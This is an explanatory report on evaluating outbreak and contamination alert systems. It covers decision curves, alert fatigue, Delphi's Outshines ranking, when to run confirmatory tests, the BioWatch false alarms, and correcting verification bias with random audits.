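Even if people can't agree on a threshold, they may agree on which system to use. *Decision curve analysis* scores each system across the whole range of thresholds that anyone considers reasonable. The score is called *net benefit*:

net benefit = (true alerts − false alerts × *t* / (1 − *t*)) / number of cases

The threshold is *t*, and *t*/(1 − *t*) equals *F*/*M*. At a threshold of 5%, 19 false alarms cancel out one true alert. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares this ratio to an exchange rate. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 events in every 100 cases with no false alarms.

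The table applies the formula to 10,000 site-days, of which 100 are contaminated. The broad system, from the earlier example, produces 90 true alerts and 495 false ones. A stricter system produces 60 true alerts and 99 false ones. The figures are net benefit multiplied by 10,000, and never closing a beach would score 0 in every row.

| Threshold | False alarms that cancel one true alert | Broad system | Strict system | Close every beach every day |
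|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 80 | 58 | −102 |
| 5% | 19 | 64 | 55 | −421 |
| 10% | 9 | 35 | 49 | −1,000 |
| 20% | 4 | −34 | 35 | −2,375 |

The broad system is better at thresholds below about 7%, and the strict one is better above that. Two officials who favour thresholds of 10% and 20% disagree about how harmful a false alert is compared with a missed event, but both should buy the strict system. Both systems give only a yes-or-no result, so their counts of true and false alerts are the same in every row. For a model that gives probabilities, evaluators recount the alerts at each threshold.

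*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simpler way to read the results. A system is better than never acting if its PPV is above the threshold, and better than always acting if the event rate among unflagged cases is below it. The broad system has a PPV of 15%, and about 0.1% of its unflagged site-days are contaminated, so it is worth using at any threshold between those two figures.

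This test changes the assessment of Chicago's 2017 beach trial. The model's PPV was 27%, but 71 (5.6%) of the 1,257 beach-days it didn't flag were contaminated. For anyone who accepted a threshold of 5%, posting an advisory at all 14 beaches every day would have been better than following the model. At 10%, following the model was better than posting advisories everywhere every day or never posting them. With a lower alert threshold, the model might have done better at 5%.

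An authority can't use a decision curve to choose its alert threshold, because the data behind the curve cover predictions and outcomes but not the downsides of acting. Kerr and colleagues warn against picking the threshold with the highest net benefit, which is usually very low.

Statisticians disagree about how much uncertainty to show on the curves. Vickers and colleagues argue that someone who has to choose now should take the option with the highest expected benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Hoessly advises showing confidence bands. The bands are useful for outbreak alerts because an agency can usually extend a silent trial instead of choosing immediately, and with only a handful of events, the ranking of two systems could easily reverse.

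### Reviewers' time as a second limit

The cost rule treats every alert separately, as if staff had time for them all. *Syndromic Surveillance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of a system in each of about 3,000 US counties that raises a false alarm only once in a thousand days. Together, these systems would still raise about three false alarms a day. Real systems raise far more because they track many symptoms and age groups in each county. *What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways?* (Coletta and Zhou, 2019) reports that the US national system generates 35,000 alerts a week and that a local system can generate 5,000. At five minutes each, 35,000 alerts a week would occupy about 73 full-time reviewers.

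An office can raise its threshold until its staff can handle the number of alerts. *Use of Automated Ambulatory-Care Encounter Records for Detection of Acute Illness Clusters* proposed this in 2002, suggesting that an authority could ask to hear only about clusters so unusual that chance would produce one at most every three months. But a threshold set this way depends on how many staff the office has. If a staff shortage pushes the threshold from a probability of 5% to 20%, the office is acting as if a miss were as bad as four false alarms instead of 19. Calculating that ratio at least shows managers how much the shortage has changed the weight given to a miss.

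### How Delphi replaced alerts with a ranking

The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University collects health data and supplies them to public-health organisations, mostly in the United States. Its daily intake grew a thousandfold in three years, to between 3 and 4 million data points in more than 200,000 series. A series might be the share of positive COVID-19 tests in one county.

*Alerting Systems are Incompatible with Modern Public Health Data Monitoring* (Joshi, 2024) reports that Delphi first used ordinary threshold alerts. The system predicted each value, measured how far the real value was from the prediction, adjusted that difference for the normal variation in the series and raised an alert if the adjusted difference was large enough. Flagging just 1% of the data produced tens of thousands of alerts a day.

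The group tried a stricter threshold, meant to flag only one value in 10,000. But each series had only a few hundred past values, too few to estimate how extreme a one-in-10,000 value would be. Applying one rule to every series missed important events in those the rule fitted badly. Tuning hundreds of signals by hand was tedious, and Delphi turned the alerts off.

After a day of uninteresting alerts, reviewers couldn't tell whether the country was calm or the thresholds were wrong. They went back to searching dashboards by hand, often guided by what they had heard on the news. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) reports that these manual searches missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

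Delphi then built Outshines, which sorts the data points instead of flagging them. Joshi, Townes and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams*, describe the method:

1. Predict each value from those on nearby days, and measure how unusual the error is for that series.
2. Multiply the result by the logarithm of the region's population and the logarithm of the series' length. This moves populous places and long records up the list.
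3. Group related regions, such as the counties in one hospital area. For each day in the surrounding four weeks (or the past two, if later data don't exist yet), note the highest result in each group.
4. Pool these daily highs from all 369 groups, to show how extreme the most extreme values have been lately.
5. Score each new value by where it falls among the pooled highs, and sort the list.

An older ranking method left about 14,000 values tied for first place each day, while Outshines left about 21. Reviewers typically read the top 20 to 25. For one week in 2023, they checked ten random values from the older method's tie, then the ten that Outshines ranked highest. They found about four times as many values worth investigating in the Outshines set. This is good evidence for the Outshines ranking, although it covers only one week.

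### The 54-fold gain

Delphi later built a full review system around the ranking and evaluated it for three months on up to 5 million data points a day. Its developers added filters, then maps of where high scores were concentrated, then a display of how scores changed as the data were revised. Each stage lasted three to four weeks. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues report in *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* that reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as before, and recorded up to 49 in a session, compared with one or two previously.

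The baseline for this gain was the manual dashboard, which reviewers had adopted after giving up on alerts, although the abstract describes the gain as one over "traditional alert-based methods". The gain was fivefold over a prototype that showed the top-ranked series on a plain web page. The evaluation didn't measure how fast reviewers would have worked with a manageable number of threshold alerts.

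An "event" in this evaluation was anything a reviewer thought worth recording, including errors in the data, so the 54-fold gain does not mean that Delphi found 54 times as many outbreaks. Part of the gain came from easier record-keeping. One reviewer recalled spending much of the earlier sessions scrolling, sorting and documenting. The evaluation had only three reviewers. Reviewers had also helped design the system over 18 months, so an office that simply installed the software might gain much less.

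The quality of the records is harder to judge than the speed. Reviewers never corrected a record during the evaluation, which could mean that the records were right or that nobody rechecked them. There is stronger evidence in the wider patterns that reviewers began to notice, such as repeated jumps in respiratory illness across several counties in Puerto Rico, because they had recorded no such patterns with the dashboard. In a later check, these patterns corresponded to notable public-health events.

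### Why a ranking doesn't settle when to act

The list has a top entry every day, even when nothing is wrong. A high Outshines score means that a value is extreme compared with other recent values. The score isn't a probability, so the cost rule can't use it until Delphi has recalibrated it against confirmed events.

Reviewers also have to decide when to stop reading, and that stopping point acts as a threshold. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer may stop after several uninteresting rows, and believe that reviewers miss far more events by never reaching them than by misjudging them. It makes sense to use the ranking to decide what to read first, and a calibrated probability and the cost rule to decide what to do about each row.

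### Alert fatigue among staff

Coletta and Zhou report that American surveillance staff frequently ignore statistical alerts because there are so many. *Resolving the 'Boy Who Cried Wolf' Syndrome* says staff also ignore them because the alerts usually turn out to have little or no public-health significance. Both accounts come from people who know the systems well, but neither measures whether the same staff respond less as the number of alerts rises.

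*Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response* followed 1,969 alerts about respiratory illness in Ontario between October 2013 and February 2015. Local health units reported some action on 946 of them (48%). Alerts averaged about 27 a week across all the units in the study, compared with 35,000 in the American national system. The lower volume may explain Ontario's better response, although the two countries differ in other ways. The records were also inconsistent, because staff sometimes wrote that no response was needed and then described one.

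Staff can be right to ignore an alert. *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*, an overview of the software behind the American alerts, explains that alerts are meant to direct the attention of limited staff, and that successful users don't respond to an algorithm alone. In Austrian reception centres for asylum seekers, only 26 of 405 automated signals led to what staff there called an alert, according to *A Syndrome-Based Surveillance System for Infectious Diseases Among Asylum Seekers*. This is the 6.4% "alert rate" in Zhang's review, which is closer to a PPV than the name suggests. When so few signals lead to an alert, staff could still follow up about three signals a week, but not 5,000.

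### Whether the public stops listening

The studies of public reactions cited here all concern weather, floods or evacuations, and they disagree. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) summarises research on the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make people ignore later warnings. A large 2015 telephone survey found that people's responses to tornado warnings were related to the actual false-alarm rate. But in an experiment with weather warnings, the effects were too small to suggest that reducing false alarms would improve compliance. A 2019 online survey found no link between people's responses and the actual false-alarm rate, and people who *believed* that false alarms were common took more precautions.

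*VigiFlood* (2020) asked people in France how they react after what seems to be a false flood alert. About 18% said they become less vigilant, while 59% said they are always vigilant. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 people, many of whom had recently lived through a flood, and their answers may not match their behavior. The survey's more useful point is that French flood alerts cover a whole department, so a correct alert looks false to people in every town the flood doesn't reach.

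Health warnings may be even more likely than tornado warnings to look false. People can see afterwards whether a tornado came, but they can't see bacteria, so the water can look clean to a swimmer even when a red flag is correct. Publishing the laboratory result after each warning, including results that show the warning was wrong, would at least let people judge the system on its record.

If false alarms do weaken later warnings, *F* should include that loss. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of direct harm and another unit by reducing later compliance. With *M* at 19, the threshold rises from 5% to 9.5%. The damage can also be permanent, since people who stop trusting alerts on their phones can switch many of them off, as *Tale of Seven Alerts* (2021) points out. Better detection, the best remedy in the mathematical model of *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019), reduces false alarms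 without adding the misses that a higher threshold would.

### Who sets the costs, and for whom

Developers can calculate a threshold, but they have no special knowledge of how much a lost day's swimming or a missed outbreak matters. *Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam* found that accuracy varied between regions and with the number of cases that counted as an outbreak. It suggests letting local decision-makers choose that number to suit their dengue patterns and capacity to respond. An authority can also survey the people affected. Boudreaux (2021), in *Economic Damages of Water Quality Warnings at Great Lake Beaches*, used a survey of visitors to 28 beaches in Michigan and Ohio to estimate what warnings cost them. Surveys of visitors leave out local businesses, though. Closures and misses also often harm different people, so someone accountable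 to all of them has to make the final choice. That person should publish the ratio of *M* to *F* along with the threshold so that others can challenge it.

A single threshold can serve small communities badly even if everyone accepts its trade-offs. Suppose a village normally has one case of an illness a week and a city has 100. A rule that flags any doubling would raise a false alarm by chance about one week in four in the village, and almost never in the city. A rule that flags 20 extra cases would suit the city but might miss an outbreak in the village until much of the village was ill.

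Delphi's users told the group they worried that an opaque AI system might overlook less populous regions, as earlier alerting methods had. Yet the 2023 version of Outshines multiplied each result by the logarithm of population because its reviewers gave priority to populous places. This seemingly technical setting is a judgement about whose outbreaks matter most. With series of equal length, a change in a county of 10,000 people had to be 1.75 times as unusual as one in a state of 10 million to get the same score.

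The cost rule can have the same effect. Sending an investigator costs about as much in a small town as in a large one, but an outbreak in the small town can infect fewer people. If *M* is proportional to population and equals 19 for a town of 10,000, it is 1.9 for a town of 1,000, and the threshold for sending someone is 5% in the larger town and 34% in the smaller one. An authority that finds this unacceptable can count harm per resident instead, or give more weight to places far from a hospital.

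Results averaged over a whole population can hide differences between groups. Kerr and colleagues give an example of two models whose decision curves are almost identical for the whole population. Two groups within it have different costs, and therefore different thresholds, so a different model is better for each. They recommend plotting a separate curve for each group. For a health department, this would mean evaluating models separately for its rural and urban districts.

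## Deciding when an alert needs a laboratory or field check

Under the cost rule, a beach manager either closes the beach or leaves it open, based only on the model's probability. In practice, the manager can often test the water before deciding. A test costs money and takes time, so the manager needs to know which alerts justify one.

### When testing first is cheapest

Suppose a perfect test gives its result at once and costs *K*, in the same units as the false-alarm cost *F* and the miss cost *M*. A manager who tests will always make the right decision, so the total expected cost is just *K*. Under the cost rule, leaving the beach open costs *pM* on average and closing it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Testing is cheaper than both when:

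*K*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *K*/*F*

If *F* = 1 and *M* = 19 as before, and the test costs a fifth as much as a needless closure (*K* = 0.2), testing is worthwhile when the chance of contamination is between about 1% and 80%. Below that range the manager should leave the beach open, and above it the manager should close it without waiting for a sample. Without a test, the expected cost of the better decision is highest at a 5% chance of contamination, where closing the beach and leaving it open both have an expected cost of 0.95. A test that costs more than 0.95 is therefore never worth buying.

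Pauker and Kassirer worked out this kind of rule for medical tests in 1980. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the limits for a test that makes mistakes. With *Se* for the test's sensitivity and *Sp* for its specificity, they are:

lower limit = (*K* + (1 − *Sp*)*F*) / (*Se* × *M* + (1 − *Sp*)*F*)

upper limit = (*Sp* × *F* − *K*) / (*Sp* × *F* + (1 − *Se*)*M*)

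If a water test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% were used on 10,000 beach-days, each with a 5% chance of contamination, about 500 days would be contaminated. The test would be positive on 450 of those days and on 190 of the 9,500 clean days. A positive result therefore raises the chance of contamination from 5% to about 70% (450 out of 640), and a negative result lowers it to about 0.5% (50 out of 9,360). The manager should close the beach after a positive result and leave it open after a negative one.

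The table gives the expected cost of each choice. The last column assumes that the manager follows the result.

| Chance of contamination | Leave open | Close | Perfect test first | Imperfect test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 3.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 9.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.16 |
| 90% | 17.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.91 |

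The imperfect test is worth running only when the chance of contamination is between about 1.3% and 27%. The upper limit falls so far because the test misses one contaminated day in ten, and a miss does serious harm. If the chance of contamination is 40%, a negative result lowers it only to about 6%, which is still above the 5% threshold for closing, so the manager should close the beach whatever the result.

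Similar reasoning applies to deciding whether to monitor a hazard at all. *A binary prototype for time-series surveillance and intervention* (Olejarz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) models an agency that tests mosquitoes every week and can advise people to stay indoors when it finds a virus. The agency should always give the advice if it imposes very little burden, and never if the burden is too great. Testing helps only between those extremes, and only if it is cheap. This mathematical result assumes the advice prevents every infection, so an agency would need local estimates before using it.

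### Where a result could change the decision

Böttcher and Felder show that a test is worth most at the probability where acting on an alert and dismissing it are equally good, which is 5% in the beach example. A model is much less certain when it gives a beach a 50% chance of contamination, but a test is less useful there because the manager already has ample reason to close the beach. The perfect test saves 0.75 units at 5% and only 0.30 at 50%, where the imperfect test costs more than it saves.

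An agency will therefore waste some visits if it sends its samplers wherever the model is least certain, or wherever the models in an ensemble disagree. The five models in the earlier example gave predictions from 10% to 50%, but every prediction was above the threshold for closing.

Malaria testing in Burkina Faso shows how the best choice can change with the patient and the season. World Health Organization guidance was to test patients with fever and treat only those who tested positive. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, calculated when a test was worthwhile, using earlier studies of 5,220 patients. These are their results when they counted only deaths:

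| Patient with fever | Chance of malaria | Range in which to test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5, rainy season | 63% | 0.2% to 3.2% | Treat at once |
| Under 5, dry season | 3.2% | 0.08% to 3.1% | Treat at once |
| 5 or older, rainy season | 25% | 3% to 61% | Test |
| 5 or older, dry season | 1.7% | 1.8% to 90% | Neither test nor treat |

For a young child in the rainy season, the chance of malaria would be too high to withhold the drug even after a negative test. Once Bisoffi and colleagues included costs, they no longer recommended the test for older patients in the rainy season, because it cost €0.71 but was worth at most €0.64.

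Two of the four patients are within 0.1 percentage points of a limit, and the inputs are not that precise. For example, the researchers assumed one death per 10,000 treatments, although the trials they relied on had recorded no death clearly due to the drug. Their formulas also leave out the harm of overusing malaria drugs, which the testing rule was meant to prevent.

Bisoffi and colleagues also cite studies in which health workers prescribed malaria drugs despite a negative test. Before sending a sampler, an agency can therefore ask its staff what they would do after a positive result and after a negative one. If they would do the same thing either way, the visit is useful only for evaluating the model.

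An investigation can be worthwhile at a much lower probability than a public warning. *Using Bayes' Rule to Define the Value of Evidence from Syndromic Surveillance* suggests that an authority might start an investigation when the odds of an outbreak pass 1 to 100 (a chance of about 1%), and consider control measures such as vaccination separately. That threshold is close to the lower limit for testing in the beach example.

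All these calculations take the model's probability as correct, which is a risky assumption when the input is unlike the training data. Suppose a model gives a beach a 0.3% chance of contamination after a kind of spill that its training records don't include. Staff think there is a 10% chance that the score is meaningless in these conditions, and that if it is, the real chance of contamination is about 20%. The overall chance is then:

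0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 20% = about 2.3%

That is above the 1.3% limit, so the beach is worth testing even though the model's own score is too low to justify a test. The 10% and the 20% are guesses, but relying on the score alone also means guessing that the model can't be wrong about spills absent from its training data. The test result also gives the developers a labelled example from the new conditions.

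### Harm suffered while waiting

A water test takes hours or days, and harm can occur during the wait whether the beach is open or closed. Suppose a perfect test gives its result halfway through the swimming day. If the manager leaves the beach open until then and the water is contaminated, swimmers suffer half the harm of a miss, or 9.5 units. If the manager closes the beach until then and the water is clean, the closure does half the harm of a false alarm, or 0.5 units.

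The manager now has four options:

| Chance of contamination | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Leave the beach open without a test |
| 2% to 5% | Test, and leave the beach open meanwhile |
| 5% to 60% | Close the beach and test at once, then reopen if the water is clean |
| Above 60% | Close the beach for the day without a test |

The wait has narrowed the range in which testing is worthwhile from 1%–80% to 2%–60%. A result that arrived after the last swimmer had gone home couldn't improve that day's decision. It might help with the next day's, but only where contamination lasts overnight, which it rarely does in Chicago.

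To decide what to do during the wait, the manager can apply the cost rule to that period alone. Let *f* be the cost of a temporary precaution if there is no hazard, and *m* the harm it prevents if there is one. The precaution is worthwhile when:

*p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*)

Here *f* is 0.5 and *m* is 9.5, so the threshold is still 5%. It stays at 5% for any length of wait if both kinds of harm build up at the same steady rate. A less harmful precaution can have a much lower threshold. If one does 0.05 units of harm and prevents the same 9.5, it is worthwhile at any chance above about 0.5%. Any alert that justified the test would then justify the precaution too.

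The harm of waiting also depends on who is at risk. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that withholding treatment does more harm when a patient is severely ill. An alert from an intensive-care ward may therefore justify precautions at a probability that would justify only a test elsewhere.

With an infectious disease, the harm accelerates as the outbreak grows, and the data arrive late. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, calculate how long reported cases take to reach an alert level after actual infections have reached it. For an epidemic growing at a steady exponential rate *r*, the lag is:

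lag = (1/*r*) × ln(1/*ρ*) + *τ*

Here *ρ* is the share of infections that doctors report and *τ* is the reporting delay. Suppose infections double every five days, doctors report half of them, and each report takes five days. Reported cases then reach the alert level ten days after infections do, and by then infections have quadrupled. If the agency waits another five days for confirmation, infections will be eight times the alert level.

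When an epidemic is shrinking, under-reporting and reporting delays partly cancel out, because under-reporting makes the count look low too soon while delays make it look high for too long. In simulations based on COVID-19, the average lag was more than six times as long during growth as during decline. Parag and colleagues conclude that the weak evidence available during growth may justify acting early. Their model compares acting now with waiting for more data, but it doesn't include the option of a test that could settle the question in a few hours. Having such a test would weaken the case for acting first.

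### Graded responses

Some developers build these intermediate choices into their alerts. TranSpread describes a possible four-level warning system for BloomNet, the algal-bloom model of Datong Lake. The levels would be based on the model's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts. A low-level alert would prompt denser sampling and equipment checks. Stronger signals could justify mobilising staff, advising the public or temporarily restricting water intake from the lake. The 72-hour forecast would guide cheap preparations and the 24-hour forecast urgent ones.

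The developers tested the forecasts on the lake's monitoring records, but the four levels and their responses are only a proposal. The release doesn't define the levels, but one simple way to do so would be to count how many of the three percentiles are above the bloom limit. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the chance of a bloom is below 10% when none is above the limit, and between 10% and 50% when only the 90th percentile is.

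With costs like those in the beach example, this scheme would start sampling too late. The imperfect test was worth using once the chance reached 1.3%, but the lake would get no alert until it reached 10%. Adding a forecast of the 99th percentile would lower the chance that triggers the first alert to about 1%. However, such an extreme percentile is hard to estimate, and the developers would need many more past blooms to check it.

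*HantaWatch* (Nanayakkara and Pokhrel, 2026) sends uncertain cases to experts instead of samplers. It is designed to sort genetic sequences of hantaviruses, which rodents carry and which can cause severe disease in people. Several laboratories train a shared model without exchanging raw sequences. The model estimates, for example, the probability that a new sequence comes from a highly dangerous type of virus. HantaWatch then assigns each sequence to high-priority review, uncertainty review or the routine queue. Reasons for review include a high risk score, low confidence and a score close to the decision boundary.

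HantaWatch defines confidence as the probability of the most likely answer. In a yes-or-no task, this is lowest when the risk is 50%. A sequence with a 6% chance of being dangerous would therefore have a confidence of 94%, even though an expert's opinion might well change what a laboratory does with it. The rule about the decision boundary would catch such a sequence only if the laboratory had set the boundary by weighing the consequences of each kind of mistake.

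Nanayakkara and Pokhrel tried the sorting in several ways:

- In a simulated deployment, HantaWatch processed 300 records as if they had no labels. It sent 72 to experts, and these were exactly the 72 that deserved priority. This is a good result for the risk score. But it says little about the uncertainty queue, because no routine record went to an expert.
- HantaWatch also produced review lists for 702 sequences from a public database. These had no suitable labels, so the researchers could not measure its accuracy.
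- In a run designed to resemble real differences between laboratories, HantaWatch flagged 380 of 420 records, 369 of them as high risk and 11 as uncertain. Experts with time for only 50 would still have to rely on the ranking within the list.
- When the task was to identify the type of illness, one run sent 360 of 524 records to uncertainty review and another sent 46 of 258. The researchers had divided the training data among the laboratories differently in the two runs.

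A sequence may be unlike HantaWatch's training data because it comes from a rare lineage or a new host, or because of a sequencing error. HantaWatch doesn't yet check for this, though its developers list such a check as future work. The low-confidence rule is a poor substitute, since a model can be highly confident about a sequence unlike any it has seen.

### Smartwatch alerts followed by a virus test

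*Detection of Common Respiratory Infections, Including COVID-19, Using Consumer Wearable Devices* (Esmaeilpour, Natarajan and colleagues, 2024) shows how an instruction to get tested works in practice. Between January and July 2022, the study enrolled 577 staff and affiliates of Northwell Health, a large hospital group in New York, and gave each a Fitbit watch to wear for 16 weeks. The model used the first 18 days of readings to establish the wearer's normal breathing rate, resting heart rate and heart-rate variability during sleep. It then used the latest five days of readings to predict whether the wearer might have a respiratory infection. Of the 577 participants, 470 completed the study and wore the watch often enough to get predictions.

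An alert told the participant to arrange a free laboratory test for a range of respiratory viruses. Staff contacted daily, for up to a week, anyone who hadn't done so. Participants received $25 for each visit, and those who completed at least 80% of their tests entered a draw for a $500 gift card. To limit the burden of testing, the system sent no further alerts for five days after each one.

| | Number |
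|---|---|
| Alerts | 665 |
| Alerts followed by a test | 512 (77%) |
| Alerts with no test | 153 (23%) |
| Infections found after an alert | 63 |
| of which COVID-19 | 29 |

Among the alerts that led to a test, 12% reflected an infection, so participants took about eight tests for each infection found. The researchers report a PPV of about 9% for all respiratory infections and 4% for COVID-19, but they counted every untested alert as false. The true PPV for all respiratory infections is probably between 9% and 12%, because some participants may have skipped the test when they knew of a harmless cause. In surveys after 569 of the alerts, participants attributed almost half of those alerts to causes such as stress, poor sleep, hard exercise or alcohol.

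For a nurse about to start a shift, a 12% chance of infection could easily justify a test, and wearing a mask until the result arrives is an easy precaution. But health workers ignored almost a quarter of the alerts to get tested, even with free tests, payments and daily reminders. A health department that only sent alerts to the public should expect a lower response.

Asking about symptoms first might reduce the number of tests needed. Of the 31 laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 infections among participants, 25 came with a cough, sore throat or runny nose, while 9% of people with negative tests reported a symptom. However, the researchers counted symptoms from ten days before the test to ten days after it. Some of these symptoms would have appeared too late to inform the decision to test, and an alert is most useful before symptoms begin.

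The study is less reliable about the infections that the watch missed. Laboratory tests found 66 infections, and alerts had preceded 62 of them. Participants also reported 14 infections from home tests, and an alert had preceded only one. The researchers suggest that uncertain dates for the home tests may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that participants usually went to the laboratory because of an alert, so the watch had already flagged most of the infections found there. The study didn't routinely test people who received no alert.

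### BioWatch and the limits of confirmation

Even after a laboratory confirms that a sample contains something, officials may not know whether there is a hazard. The US Department of Homeland Security has faced this problem since 2003 with BioWatch, which collects air in more than 30 urban areas to give early warning of a biological attack. BioWatch relies on laboratory tests and doesn't use machine learning. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes the process. Technicians take filters from the air samplers to public-health laboratories, where staff test them for DNA from the target organisms. If the first test is positive, staff run several more for other parts of the same organism's DNA. If those are also positive, the laboratory declares an "actionable result", 12 to 36 hours after the sampler captured the material.

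BioWatch laboratories declared 149 actionable results from 2003 to 2014, including 31 in 2007 alone. None came from an attack or a threat to public health. Most came from tests for the bacterium that causes tularemia (rabbit fever), and experts attribute them to a harmless relative that lives naturally in the environment. Scientists had no reason to measure how common such relatives were until BioWatch began to detect them.

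Repeating a test protects less against this kind of error than it seems to. Böttcher and Felder give formulas for acting only when two tests are both positive, assuming that the tests' errors are independent. With two water tests like the one above, specificity would rise from 98% to 99.96%, while sensitivity would fall from 90% to 81%. But if a harmless relative shares the DNA that both tests detect, both will give false positives, and the second test will add much less protection than the formulas imply.

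Laboratories had analysed millions of BioWatch samples by 2011, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011), so fewer than one in 10,000 led to an actionable result. That specificity would be excellent for a beach model, but the base rate of attacks was zero, so the PPV was also zero.

Officials disagree about whether these results were false positives. Homeland Security has argued that they were not, because the tests had detected the DNA they were designed to detect. The committee that wrote the 2011 report replied that they were false positives from an operational perspective, since no attack had taken place. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also call them false positives, according to GAO. The two sides use different reference standards. Homeland Security's standard, whether the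 target DNA was present, is useful to a laboratory checking that its test works as designed. A health officer deciding whether to hand out antibiotics needs the committee's standard, whether an attack took place, because the system exists to detect attacks.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* reports that false alarms threatened to disrupt the 2004 Super Bowl in Houston and the 2008 Democratic convention in Denver. Health authorities decided to disregard them, sometimes after hours of tense discussion. In 2005, officials considered closing the National Mall in Washington after a detection there. The detection didn't fully meet the criteria for an actionable result, and local officials learned of it four to five days after the event.

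BioWatch introduced a stricter criterion and new tests in 2011 and 2012, partly to distinguish the tularemia bacterium from its relatives. Laboratories declared no actionable results in 2013 or 2014. GAO considers this consistent with an improvement, but it did not analyse the cause, and the yearly totals had already varied widely for unexplained reasons. A fall in false alarms also doesn't show that the system could detect an attack, and GAO found that Homeland Security lacked reliable information about whether it could.

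After an actionable result, officials may need another one to two days to collect more environmental samples and health data. Some officials told the 2011 committee that they would be unlikely to give people preventive drugs based on a BioWatch result alone, and would wait for patients to fall ill. Their caution is understandable after so many false alarms, but a real attack could require drugs for several million people within two to three days, and waiting for patients would use up much of the time that BioWatch was meant to save.

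## Estimating missed events when only alerts are tested

The smartwatch study may have found few missed infections because it didn't routinely test people who received no alert. Statisticians call this distortion *verification bias*, which arises when staff test flagged cases more often than unflagged ones.

The bias is worst when an agency tests only its alerts. In the example of 10,000 site-days, the system raised 585 alerts, of which 90 were correct, and missed 10 contaminated site-days. If samplers test only the 585 alerts, every contaminated site-day they find will have been flagged, so the system's sensitivity appears to be 100%. It would appear the same if the system had missed 1,000 contaminated site-days.

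The same tests give the right PPV of 90/585, or about 15%. But they give a wrong specificity of 0%, because every clean site-day that the samplers visited had an alert. The agency can correct the specificity without more tests by counting the 9,415 site-days without alerts as clean. Even if 100 of those were missed events, the specificity would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The same assumption doesn't work for sensitivity, because 100 misses would outnumber the 90 correct alerts.

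Medical researchers have often overlooked this problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had verification bias. Doctors are reluctant to order a biopsy for someone whose scan looks normal, just as an agency is reluctant to run a laboratory test on water that its model rates as clean.

### What a random audit adds

To estimate how many events it misses, the agency has to test some unflagged site-days, chosen at random so that they represent the rest. If a share *q* of the unflagged site-days is contaminated, the chance that *n* random tests all come back clean is (1 − *q*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so when every test is clean, statisticians use 3/*n* as a 95% upper limit on *q*, a method called the "rule of three". If 300 tests all come back clean, the upper limit is about 1%.

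With 300 clean tests the limit is 1%, which allows about 94 misses among the 9,415 unflagged site-days. The system's sensitivity could then be as low as 90 out of 184, or 49%. Larger audits give tighter limits:

| Unflagged site-days tested, all clean | Misses still possible | Lowest plausible sensitivity | Chance of an all-clean audit if there are 10 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 94 | 49% | 72% |
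| 600 | 47 | 66% | 52% |
| 1,250 | 23 | 80% | 24% |
| 3,000 | 9 | 91% | 2% |

For any target sensitivity *S*, the number of clean tests needed is about:

*n* = 3 × unflagged cases × *S* / (true alerts × (1 − *S*))

Showing that the sensitivity is at least 80% takes about 1,250 tests, more than twice as many as the agency ran on its alerts. The agency can instead test 300 unflagged site-days a season for four seasons and get nearly the same limit, as long as neither the beaches nor the model changes much.

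A large audit will probably find some misses, which gives the agency an estimate instead of a limit. If 3,000 tests found three contaminated site-days, the estimate would be about nine misses in total and a sensitivity of 91%, with a 95% interval from about 77% to 98%. A small audit gives much less stable estimates. With 300 tests, one contaminated sample would imply about 31 misses and a sensitivity of 74%, while none would imply a sensitivity of 100%.

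The audit also needs a test that rarely gives false positives. The water test in the previous section had a specificity of 98%, so it would be positive for about six of 300 clean samples. Scaling up the audit results would turn those six false positives into an estimated 188 misses. The agency should therefore retest every positive audit sample with a stricter method before counting it.

### Weighting each test by its chance of happening

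*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for testing some cases more often than others. It weights each tested case by one divided by its chance of being tested. If staff test one in ten cases in a group, each result from that group counts as ten.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example of 500 people scanned for cancer. Doctors biopsy most of those with an abnormal scan and a few of the others.

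| Scan | People | Biopsies | Weight per biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 1.33 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Weighting lowers the sensitivity to 57% (67 of 117) and raises the specificity from 58% to 91%. Cronin and Vickers use an older formula that is equivalent to weighting in this case.

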